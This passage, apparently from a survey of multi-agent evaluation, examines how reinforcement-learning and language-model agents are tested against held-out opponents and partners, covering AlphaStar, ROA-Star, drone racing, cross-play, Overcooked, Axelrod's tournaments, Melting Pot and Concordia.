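Human data made a much larger difference than exploiters. Agents that only imitated human players rated 936, while agents trained without human data rated 149, below the game's "very easy" bot at 418. The measured benefit of exploiters is for a league that starts from human play, and may not apply to one that starts without human data.

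Vinyals and colleagues also compared ways of choosing opponents, using leagues with only main agents:

| Opponents during training | Rating |
|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1143 |
| Past versions, with the hardest ones more often (prioritized) | 1273 |
| Current versions only (plain self-play) | 1519 |
| Half current versions, half prioritized past versions | 1540 |

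Plain self-play rated only 21 points below the mixed method, but it led to much more forgetting. Each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, was 46% for plain self-play and about 70% for the other three methods. Playing past versions therefore protected agents against forgetting, but agents that played only past versions were hundreds of points weaker after the same number of steps. The mixed method avoided both problems, though the ratings alone would have given a tester little reason to prefer it to plain self-play.

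Results from the full league also suggest that its main agents kept improving instead of cycling through the same strategies. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which every win rate was at least 70%. About 3 million cycles involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 involved main agents alone. Recent main agents also consistently beat older ones. But all these players belonged to the league, so the counts are weak evidence of how the main agents would perform against outside opponents.

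### AlphaStar against outside opponents

Vinyals and colleagues used three kinds of outside opponent. The first was the game's built-in Elite bot, which was too weak to measure what the league added, because a network that imitated strong human players beat it in 96% of Protoss games before any league training. The researchers also compared network designs by win rate against this bot, so it was not a held-out test.

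For the second test, DeepMind trained a separate agent to follow each of the 17 hand-picked strategies, which were fixed plans such as building flying units early. These agents trained without exploiters and stayed out of the main league. Periodically during the 44 days of league training, the researchers played 160 games between the main agents and each of the 17, and counted the matchups in which one side won more than 80 games.

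AlphaStar's main text says that the main agents did better against the 17 held-out opponents as training went on. The figure's caption says the opposite, that a growing share of the 17 beat the main agents. But the caption also describes this as evidence of robustness, so it probably has the two sides swapped. If so, this is AlphaStar's most direct evidence of improvement against held-out strategies.

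However, the count doesn't show how often the main agent lost to each strategy. A main agent that lost 75 of its 160 games to one strategy would still count as having beaten it, although a human who knew that strategy could win almost half the time. The 17 opponents also could not change their plans when they were losing.

The third test was against people on Battle.net, StarCraft II's online matchmaking system. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and the system chose its opponents from players who had agreed to take part in the experiment. The final agents played 30 games with each race and reached these ratings:

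| AlphaStar version | Protoss | Terran | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, after fine-tuning | 3607 | 3947 | 3544 |
| After 44 days of league training | 6275 | 6048 | 5835 |

The final ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server, while the imitation agents were above 84%. This is strong evidence of AlphaStar's skill in one-off games against the population of online players. Its win rates also fell as its opponents' ratings rose, at about the rate Battle.net's formula predicts, so lower-rated players did not beat it unusually often.

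The ladder results do not isolate the effect of the league. The final agents had both reinforcement learning and league training, which the imitation agents lacked, and no agent trained by plain self-play was on the ladder.

Anonymity also limited what opponents could learn. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". They ended an earlier round of testing because the agent lost its anonymity after 50 games. For the final round, they spread the games over several accounts to make AlphaStar harder to recognize.

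These tests do not show how the agents would perform against a worst-case opponent. The league's exploiters searched for weaknesses during training, but Vinyals and colleagues do not report training a new exploiter against the finished agents. In *FightLadder*'s Street Fighter experiments, new exploiters beat league agents about as often as they beat agents trained with a much simpler method.

### The cannon rush and ROA-Star

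Huang and colleagues report that some of DeepMind's published recordings of the ladder games show Grandmaster players easily beating AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. In a cannon rush, a Protoss player sneaks gun turrets into the opponent's base early in the game. Huang and colleagues think AlphaStar was vulnerable because it rarely sent units to see what its opponent was doing. They do not say how many games it lost this way.

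The cannon rush was also one of the 17 held-out strategies. Vinyals and colleagues do not give results for each strategy, so AlphaStar may have done badly against the test agent that used it too. Or it may have beaten that agent but lost to people who carried out the rush better. Testing against one opponent that uses a strategy does not show how an agent would do against everyone who uses it.

Huang and colleagues built ROA-Star to fix such weaknesses by giving exploiters specific plans and rewarding agents for scouting. They compared it with their own reimplementation of AlphaStar, with equal computing resources, after ten days of training. Each main agent played 100 games against every frozen player from both leagues:

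| Main agent after ten days | Average win rate | Lowest win rate against any player |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar reimplementation | 70.2% | 1% |
| ROA-Star | 84.1% | 44% |

The reimplementation averaged 70.2%, but at least one player beat it in 99 of 100 games. Comparing whole leagues by relative population performance also favored ROA-Star, whose best mixture of players would win 78% of games.

For each agent, some of these opponents came from its own league, so it had trained against them or against similar agents, while the rest came from the rival league and were new to it. Separate results for the two groups would have shown more clearly how much each agent's skill generalized. The comparison also covers only one race and one map, and DeepMind trained the original AlphaStar for longer and with more compute. The 1% is therefore weak evidence of how exploitable the original was.

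Shorter, five-day experiments separate the effects of ROA-Star's changes. Giving exploiters randomly chosen plans raised the main agent's lowest win rate against the other main agents, and choosing plans based on the main agent's past results with them raised it further. This is evidence that the plans exploiters try matter, as well as whether the league has exploiters.

The researchers tested the scouting changes against four opponents, each trained to follow a single plan. The changes raised the main agent's win rate from 22% to 52% against the one that built its plan around Stalkers, a type of ranged unit, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against the other three. With the changes, the agent also varied its buildings more to suit its opponent.

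### Twenty games against the same professional

ROA-Star's tests against people addressed the question that AlphaStar's ladder games left open. Three professional players each played 20 games against the finished agent, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch recordings between games, and the researchers encouraged them to try different strategies to find a weakness. Two chose to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss, and the third took a flat fee.

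ROA-Star beat Cyan 12–8 and tied 10–10 with each of Jieshi and MacSed. In a separate test, it beat herO, then the second-ranked Protoss player in the world, 3–2.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals found no strategy that could continuously beat ROA-Star, because its overall win rate never ended below 50%. But the overall rate gives too much weight to the early games. ROA-Star won the opening best-of-five against each player, with three wins and at most two losses. To finish 10–10 against Jieshi and MacSed, it must then have won seven and lost at least eight of the remaining games against each, so these players won more than half of their games once they had some experience with the agent.

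That decline is modest compared with KataGo's near-total defeats by trained exploiters. ROA-Star stayed competitive with professionals who had studied it, which is better evidence of robustness than a few games against players new to it. But 20 games gave each player little time to find weaknesses, and the players had no exploiter to learn from.

### Adding fixed opponents to a card-game league

A league's frozen players are mostly earlier versions of the agents being trained, so developers may want to add opponents from elsewhere. *Alpha-Kitten* examines how often an agent should play these outside opponents, using a two-player version of the card game Exploding Kittens. Players take turns drawing from a shuffled deck, and a player who draws the exploding card without a card to defuse it loses.

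The study's training recipes A and A-plus both start by copying the same six players, then train for 1.25 million games against a pool of 30 fixed opponents and a growing number of frozen copies of the learner. The only difference is that in A-plus, 40% of the opponent draws are limited to the fixed opponents. Neither league includes exploiters.

Three other recipes change more than this. B-grpo and B-ppo copy six versions of an agent trained with a single algorithm, and their fixed opponents were also trained with it. D starts from random weights, and its only fixed opponent is a player that moves at random.

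The researchers saved versions of each agent during training and entered the best 20 across all recipes in a final tournament with 2,000 games per pairing. These agents also played a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The language models received the same information as the agents, as text.

| Recipe | Language models' win rate against it | Its win rate against the random player | Its win rate against the rule-based bot | Average rank among the 20 agents |
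|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| B-grpo | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| D | 12.4% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |
| B-ppo | 13.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
| A | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |

A-plus did best against all four outside opponents, and the language models won half as often against it as against A. But the three A-plus agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the tournament. The paper describes this as a trade-off between beating other league agents and handling unfamiliar play.

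A-plus's training pool included the random player and the rule-based bot, so only the language models were new to it. Both models were also weak. Against the random player, Qwen broke even and Gemma won 66% of its games. Both rarely used one of the game's strongest moves, passing an attack back to the opponent with two extra turns added, although their instructions explained the rule. The trained agents did this in 31.9% of their attacks, compared with 0.6% for Qwen and 3.7% for Gemma. The results therefore support the narrower claim that A-plus was better at beating weak players, including two it had never met.

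The tournament also tested each A-plus agent mostly against new opponents, since 17 of the 19 players it faced came from other training runs. A-plus did badly against most of these stronger opponents, so playing against more fixed opponents did not make it more robust in general.

B-grpo's high ranks may be somewhat inflated. Nine of the 20 agents in the tournament were saved versions from one B-grpo run, and the later ones had trained against frozen copies of the earlier ones. Up to eight of a B-grpo agent's 19 opponents were therefore its own earlier versions.

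### How much the card-game result depends on single runs

The comparison between A and A-plus is well designed because only one setting changed, but it rests on only one training run for each. The researchers trained each recipe once with each of two learning algorithms, always with the same random seed, and all 20 agents in the tournament came from runs with one of those algorithms, GRPO. The 14.8% and 7.3% therefore compare five saved versions from one run with three from another. More test games cannot show whether a second pair of runs would give the same result.

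The study also can't say how often A faced fixed opponents, because the researchers started recording this only after A had finished training. For A-plus, the share was 58% to 60% in the last tenth of training. A rough estimate for A is possible. If 40% of A-plus's draws had to be fixed opponents and the total was 58%, then its unrestricted draws picked a fixed opponent about 30% of the time:

$$0.40+0.60\times 0.30=0.58.$$

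All of A's draws were unrestricted, so it may have played fixed opponents in about 30% of its games. But this estimate assumes that both agents had similar results against the pool, since these results affect which opponents the system draws.

The proposed explanation is that fixed opponents prepare an agent for unfamiliar play. The results for A and A-plus fit this, but D's result counts against it. By the end of training, D played its only fixed opponent in about 3% of games, yet the language models did worse against D than against A. D also started from a different point than A, so its result does not refute the explanation. Training agents with several different minimum shares of games against fixed opponents, and several seeds for each, would be a better test.

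The trade-off may also be avoidable. The champion, a B-grpo agent, won all 19 of its tournament matches and also won 92.2% of its games against the language models. The best A-plus agents won 92.8% of theirs, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Cycles and different winners

In an earlier tournament among 50 agents, *Alpha-Kitten* found that 15% of the trios from the top 20 formed a cycle. If every match were a coin flip, a quarter would. With only 500 games per pairing, some close matches probably went to the weaker agent by luck, which would create false cycles.

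There is better evidence that agents' strengths depended on their opponents. In 26 of the 190 pairings among those 20 agents, the lower-rated agent won by more than the 95% margin of error. Luck would have produced only about five such results even if every pair had been equally matched.

Which agent ranked best also depended on whether the researchers counted games or matches. The last version of A won more games than any other agent in the 50-agent tournament, but came eighth by matches won. It won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and lost 63% against its hardest. In the final tournament, it came second by games and ninth by matches, with 8 wins and 11 losses. Neither ranking predicted an agent's rank against the language models, with correlations of −0.12 for matches and −0.28 for games.

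### Current or past opponents in drone pursuit

*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to choose training opponents without adding exploiters: plain self-play, fictitious self-play and prioritized fictitious self-play. One drone chases another in a small arena, and the score is the share of time that the pursuer keeps the evader within 3 meters and inside its field of view. The pursuer and evader roles each received the same number of training steps under every method, with two random seeds.

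They tested the agents against two scripted opponents:

| Training method | Learned pursuer's score against scripted evader | Scripted pursuer's score against learned evader |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 85% | 12% |
| Fictitious self-play | 83% | 6% |
| Prioritized fictitious self-play | 87% | 5% |

The differences between the pursuers are smaller than the variation between seeds. The evaders trained against past opponents did better than the self-play evaders, because the scripted pursuer kept the former in view about half as often. But both scripted opponents fly at no more than half a meter per second, so they are easy opponents. All three methods also started with agents trained against a rule-based opponent, and the paper does not say whether that opponent was one of these two.

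The self-play evaders improved against the scripted pursuer at first, cutting its score from 9.5% to 4%. By the end of training, its score had risen to 12.3%, so the evaders were worse against it than when they started. The self-play pursuers also got worse at chasing older evaders. Against an evader saved after 10,000 updates, one run's pursuer scored 73% at that point in training and 54% at the end. The other run's pursuer fell from 71% to 43%. Vinyals and colleagues measured similar forgetting in StarCraft.

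But plain self-play had the best average score in both roles when Tang and colleagues paired learned pursuers with learned evaders from all three methods. Its pursuers' lead depended on their results against self-play evaders, because the prioritized pursuers did best against the other two groups. Half of the pairings between self-play agents matched training partners from the same run, and the pursuers scored 91% and 79% in those pairings. Excluding these familiar opponents could change the ranking.

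Tang and colleagues also tested a pair of learned policies on real drones. The pursuer scored 64% both in flight and in a matching simulation, which suggests that the simulator is realistic. Both policies came from plain self-play, so the flights do not help compare the training methods.

### Drone racing

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained drones to race in groups of four. Their league draws opponents from the learner's own past versions 75% of the time and otherwise from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these learned to fly alone as fast as possible and cannot see other drones. The other 16 came from drones that had learned together. This league also has no exploiters.

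The researchers compared the league with four other setups in 64,000 simulated races. The opponents were drawn from 20 saved policies, four from each setup:

| Training method | Average lap time | Result in races with mixed opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Flying alone | 4.93 s | Crashed in most races |
| Four drones learning together | 5.02 s | Fewer crashes, but unreliable against unfamiliar opponents |
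| Fictitious self-play | 5.06 s | Completed about 80% of the race on average |
| League | 4.96 s | Highest completion of all |

The fifth setup used the same league but processed information about opponents in a simpler way. It did worse, so the network design also contributed to the league's result.

The league policies may have had more exposure to opponents like those in the test. Eight of the 20 test policies came from methods that also supplied the league's fixed pool, and the paper does not say whether any of those eight were also in the pool. Agents trained by fictitious self-play had trained only against their own past versions. A stricter test would have used opponents from a method that neither group had trained against.

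Races between identical copies avoid much of this problem because no other method's drones take part. In races of four, league-trained drones and those trained by fictitious self-play both completed about 90% of the race. In races with more drones than either method had used in training, the league-trained drones did better, although their completion rate fell to 56% with eight. This is evidence that league training does more than teach drones to recognize particular opponents.

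Tests against training partners can be misleading, as the drones that learned together show. They almost never collided with each other, because each had settled into a different path around the course. When copies of one such drone raced each other, their completion rate was only about 60%.

Geles and colleagues then raced the league policy against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, the policy completed every lap, while Schaepper averaged 53% of the race before crashing. In four races between Schaepper and three autonomous drones, the autonomous drones completed 92% on average, compared with 91% in races among four autonomous drones, so racing a human did not noticeably increase their crashes.

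These races tested the drones against a new kind of opponent, but they were few and involved only one human. The autonomous drones also received every drone's position and speed from a motion-capture system, while Schaepper flew by onboard video. No policy trained by the other methods raced against him, so the results do not show how much of the drones' success came from the league.

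## Games that are cooperative, mixed or have more than two players

Exploitability measures how far an agent falls short of what an equilibrium strategy guarantees in a two-player zero-sum game. That guarantee fails when players share goals, when their goals only partly conflict, or when there are more than two players. Testers then have to measure how well an agent plays with particular partners and against particular opponents, so the choice of those players matters even more.

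### Why low exploitability is no longer a guarantee

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A driver who always keeps left is playing an equilibrium strategy but scores 0 with anyone who keeps right.

In their 2017 paper, Lanctot and colleagues use a measure called NashConv, which extends exploitability to such games. It adds up what each player could gain by changing strategy alone:

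$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma)=\sum_i\left[\max_{\sigma_i'}u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ lists every player's strategy and $\sigma_{-i}$ lists the strategies of everyone except player $i$. If both drivers keep left, NashConv is 0. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, each could gain 1 by switching alone, so NashConv is 2. The value changes even though the driver who keeps left does the same thing in both cases. NashConv therefore measures a combination of players, and we can't use it to certify a single agent.

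In a zero-sum game, the opponent that hurts an agent most also earns the most, so a selfish opponent has a reason to look for the most harmful strategy. In other games, that strategy can also hurt the player who uses it. On the narrow road, for example, the partner who hurts a left-hand driver most also scores 0. A tester who trains an exploiter for such a game therefore has to decide whether it should maximize its own reward or minimize the agent's.

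A strategy with the best worst case can also score poorly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Always defecting guarantees at least 1 point a round, and no strategy can guarantee more. But two players who always defect each earn 1 point a round, when they could earn 3 by cooperating.

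With more than two players, opponents can also act together. Suppose three players each pick heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two loses 2 points while the other two gain 1 each. If all three toss fair coins, they average 0 and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so NashConv is 0. But suppose two of them secretly agree to copy a single shared coin toss. Whatever the third player picks, it differs from them half the time and loses 2 points, so it averages −1 a round.

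In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people and language models played a game of conquest with private negotiations and non-binding deals. The people were significantly less reliable partners than the models, so an agent tested only among language models would meet more trustworthy allies than it would among people.

### Cross-play and joint-policy correlation

Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs that never met. Lanctot and colleagues trained the same method several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired the first player from each run with the second player from each run. In the resulting table, the diagonal holds the scores of players that trained together. If $\bar D$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average off it, the share of return lost with an unfamiliar partner is

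$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}.$$

They call the problem that this share measures joint-policy correlation. Suppose four runs learn the driving game, and two settle on convention A (left) and two on convention B (right):

| | Run 1 (A) | Run 2 (A) | Run 3 (B) | Run 4 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (A) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 (A) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 (B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run 4 (B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

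The diagonal averages 1. Of the 12 other entries, four are 1 and the other eight are 0, so they average one third, and the loss is 67%. A tester who looked only at this average would miss that each pair either works perfectly or fails completely.

Four runs are also too few for a precise estimate. If each run is equally likely to learn either of two conventions, two new runs match half the time and the true loss is 50%. But in one out of eight sets of four runs, all four would learn the same convention and the measured loss would be zero.

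Lanctot and colleagues measured the loss for pairs of agents that learned independently in simple grid worlds. In laser tag, an agent earns a point each time it hits the other twice. The returns below are the sum of both players' points.

| Game | Trained together | From separate runs | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, medium map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
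| Laser tag, large map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Reaching destinations | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

The averages for the medium map give 60.7%, not the published 62.5%. The last two games need little coordination, which probably explains why scores barely drop with unfamiliar partners. In laser tag, we can tell from the combined score that unfamiliar pairs made fewer successful tags, but not which player did worse.

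The parallel version of policy-space response oracles (PSRO) cut the loss on the large map to 15.0% and raised the average return when agents from separate runs played together to 15.90. But a small loss isn't enough to show skill. In the destination game, this method's return didn't drop with unfamiliar partners, yet it averaged only 91.5 with them, compared with 106.3 for the independent learners. Testers should therefore report the average returns with training partners and with unfamiliar ones, as well as the loss.

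### Unseen partners in Overcooked and Hanabi

Researchers call cooperating successfully with a new partner at the first meeting "zero-shot coordination", and they often test it in the cooperative games Overcooked and Hanabi. In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering dishes. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) uses three common kinds of test partner in Overcooked: agents from other training runs, a network that imitates people, and people themselves.

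The table shows average returns from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) in two of the six kitchens of Overcooked V2, a newer version of the game. In the second kitchen, partners have to establish a convention while they play.

| Method | Kitchen 1, own partner | Kitchen 1, other runs | Kitchen 2, own partner | Kitchen 2, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
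| Self-play | 172 | 36 | 145 | −81 |
| Other-Play | 149 | 47 | 121 | −3 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22 | 1 | 35 | 6 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 196 | 174 | 172 |

Self-play agents lose 79% of their return in the first kitchen. Other-Play, which discourages agents from making arbitrary choices between equivalent options, reduces the loss but does not remove it. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a set of partners that learned by self-play. The gap in that agent's performance between partners is small, mainly because it does badly with all of them.

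In the last row, a language model wrote a program for each cook, tested the programs with each other and revised them. The model was told that the goal was to work with independently made partners, but each run started afresh, without access to other runs' programs. Because every run used the same model, shared habits could have made the programs compatible. But Chirra and colleagues found that programs written by different companies' models also worked together, including in newly designed kitchens.

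*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports much worse results. Its language-model agents often failed to agree on a convention even in simple games, and they tended to justify their choice as the only natural one. Chirra and colleagues point to two advantages over earlier studies with poor results. Their models were newer and could test and revise their programs.

Pairing agents from different runs of the same code doesn't show whether they would work with agents from another team's implementation of the same method. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 22 variants of Other-Play on the cooperative game Yokai, with eight seeds each. The study dropped 11 variants whose agents did badly even with their own partners. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 with other runs of the same variant and 4.85 with runs of different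 variants. For this method and game, changing the seed was a good substitute for changing the implementation.

Cross-play between agents from different runs is a poor substitute for testing with different kinds of partner. Several existing methods score well in such cross-play in Hanabi, but human players often agree beforehand on what their hints will mean. Chirra and colleagues therefore used two kinds of outside partner, a bot that follows one such set of conventions and bots trained on more than 147,000 human games. When language models received the conventions in writing, the programs they wrote worked better with the convention-following bot than earlier methods did. The same programs did worse than the best earlier methods in cross-play between runs, so that test alone would have missed their advantage with the bot.

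### How ZSC-Eval chooses partners

Real partners may play in ways that no training run produces by itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, generate more varied partners by changing what they want:

1. Give one player extra rewards or penalties for particular events, on top of the game's normal reward. Train it with a teammate that receives only the normal reward.
2. Repeat this with many different rewards. Each repetition produces a candidate partner and a teammate that approximates the best response to it.
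3. Choose the candidates whose best responses differ most.
4. Add earlier, weaker versions of the chosen partners, so that the test covers different levels of skill.

The third step avoids choosing several partners that call for the same response. The method describes each best response by a vector $\theta_i$ of event counts from play. It computes the similarities $K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$ and looks for a set of partners that makes the determinant of $K$ large. For two responses whose vectors have length 1 and similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, which is 0 if the responses are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

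The agent's score with each partner is its return divided by the best response's return with that partner. Suppose an agent earns 60 with a weak partner when 80 was possible, and 120 with a strong one when 200 was possible. Its scores are 0.75 and 0.6, so it did worse relative to the best response with the strong partner, even though its return was higher. The method averages the middle half of the scores, which makes the average more stable but can hide complete failures with up to a quarter of partners. The paper sensibly recommends reporting the spread as well.

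To check the test partners, the researchers ranked five training methods by their results with people and compared this with the rankings from other partners. The table shows rank correlations in two kitchens:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Network imitating people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained by self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

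Plain self-play ranked last with every kind of partner, which raises all the correlations. Without it, the ranking of the other four methods with self-play partners in Counter Circuit is almost the reverse of the human ranking, with a correlation of −0.8, while the ranking with ZSC-Eval's partners still matches the human one exactly. This is encouraging evidence for ZSC-Eval, but it rests on very few methods and kitchens. The designer also has to choose which events to reward, so the partners can vary only in ways the designer thought of.

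### Prisoner's dilemma tournaments

The oldest evidence about how far results depend on the other players comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments for programs that people submitted to play it. Each program played all the others, a copy of itself and a random player, and the highest average score won. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes both tournaments. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move, won the first, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63.

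Axelrod credited its success partly to the fact that it never defects first, retaliates at once and then forgives. But tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It wins tournaments by earning high scores together with other cooperative players, so it needs enough of them in the field. The table gives total scores when every entrant plays 200 rounds against each entrant and against its own copy:

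| Entrants | Tit-for-tat | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 1,399 | 1,404 | 1,200 |
| A second tit-for-tat added | 1,999 | 1,608 | 1,800 |

"Always defect" wins the small tournament by exploiting "always cooperate". Adding one more tit-for-tat player moves it from first to last.

Axelrod's second tournament favored tit-for-tat because many entrants knew the result of the first and designed programs to resemble tit-for-tat or cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues ran the surviving code 25,000 times, players cooperated 75% of the time on average. Tit-for-tat won 63% of these reruns and a program by Otto Borufsen, third in the original contest, won 31%, so the original tournament could easily have had another winner with different random numbers.

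Knight and colleagues then added strategies from a modern library of 209. When they added one strategy at a time, tit-for-tat came first in 177 of 209 cases (85%). It came first in 61% of cases across every possible set of three additions, and in 75% with sets of four. These figures use scores averaged over many repetitions, which removes most of the luck, so the 85% is not comparable with the 63%. Adding a few entrants usually did not change the winner when most of the field stayed the same.

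Larger changes to the tournament affected the rankings more. When each move had a 1% chance of being flipped by accident, Borufsen's program came tenth, still ahead of tit-for-tat. In a tournament of all 272 strategies without such errors, tit-for-tat was not among the top 16. Automated training had produced 11 of those 16. If those 11 were trained against other strategies in the library, their success is mainly evidence that they play well against familiar opponents.

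Axelrod also found that results against just five of the strategies explained 98% of the variation in average scores across the tournament. Knight and colleagues got 96% in their version. A small suite can therefore stand in for a large field. But Axelrod identified the five from the results of that tournament, and another field might need a different five.

### Melting Pot's held-out populations

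In Axelrod's tournaments, the entries played one another. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, instead trained opponents specially for testing. Melting Pot has 21 games, called substrates, with two to 16 players. Developers can train agents in a substrate as much as they like, but not with the background population, a set of agents reserved for tests. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario, and the suite has about 85 scenarios.

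The agents under test are called the focal population. In "resident" scenarios they outnumber the background players, and in "visitor" scenarios they are the minority and may have to fit in with other players' conventions. A "universalization" scenario fills every place with copies of one agent, which can expose agents that rely on others to do part of the work. In one game about chemical reactions, agents trained with the OPRE method did well together and in the other scenarios, but badly when all the players were copies of one agent, because some had learned specialized roles.

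The score is the average return of the focal players, rescaled so that the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}.$$

An agent's score can fall when somebody adds a stronger agent. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that a later contest avoided this by scaling scores to a fixed range of baseline results. A score above 1 means that the agents beat the best baseline.

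Leibo and colleagues trained agents directly on each test scenario to estimate the highest possible return, but these agents did not always get the highest return. In games about maintaining a shared resource, they failed because each maximized its own reward when cooperation was necessary. Training a selfish best responder is therefore an unreliable way to estimate the highest possible return in a mixed game.

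The scenarios also revealed overfitting that training scores had hidden. In Stag Hunt, where cooperating helps a player only if others cooperate too, some agents trained to maximize the group's reward did about as well among themselves as selfish agents did. With the background population, they scored closer to random play, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors exploited them. But in Clean Up, where somebody has to clean a river for berries to grow, only agents trained for the group's reward did significantly better than random.

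An agent in a mixed game can also earn a high score by making everyone else worse off, so Melting Pot lets testers measure the background players' returns as well. On average, those players earned higher returns when they played with agents trained to maximize the group's reward.

### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied this design to language models in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams submitted agents to the 2024 contest, which had five kinds of text-based situation: choosing a pub with friends, haggling over fruit, organizing a strike, negotiating an alliance between villages, and competing on a reality show. Every agent used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the code around it, such as its memory and instructions.

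During development, teams could test their agents on public scenarios once a day. The organizers then scored the final agents on 14 held-out scenarios with new settings and new background players, again in resident and visitor versions. The five kinds of situation stayed the same, so the results measure how well agents handled new versions of familiar problems.

Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. They struggled most when a scenario required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions. Several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this may indicate overfitting, although the held-out scenarios could also have been harder. The model was small even in 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models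 can do.

The five leading entries and the baseline then played each other, and the order changed:

| Agent | Elo in held-out scenarios | Elo in the final |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

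Only 26 points separated the top five in the held-out scenarios, giving the first an expected win rate of 54% against the fifth. Luck may therefore explain some of the reshuffling. The winner's rank in the final is more certain, because three other ranking methods gave the same top three in the same order. Those methods placed in2ai_megamind fourth instead of last, but its strong results with the organizers' background players still did not carry over to games with the other finalists.

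### Copies, scripts and other models

Testing a language model only with copies of itself can be misleading even when the copies cooperate. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a game in which a group avoids a shared loss only if its members contribute enough. Copies may contribute the right amount because they respond to the stakes or because they always follow the same rule, and their play can look the same in both cases. Scripted partners can distinguish the two. When the scripts made every contribution a waste, the best response was to contribute nothing, but every model contributed something. Two kept contributing even after the outcome was settled.

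Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six language models in every combination on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. All six consistently defected when they played a game only once. The researchers then tried repeating the games, showing players each other's records, letting a mediator choose for them, and allowing contracts with payments between players. Mediators and contracts worked best. When games were repeated, the setting in which tit-for-tat became famous, cooperation dropped sharply if the co-players varied.
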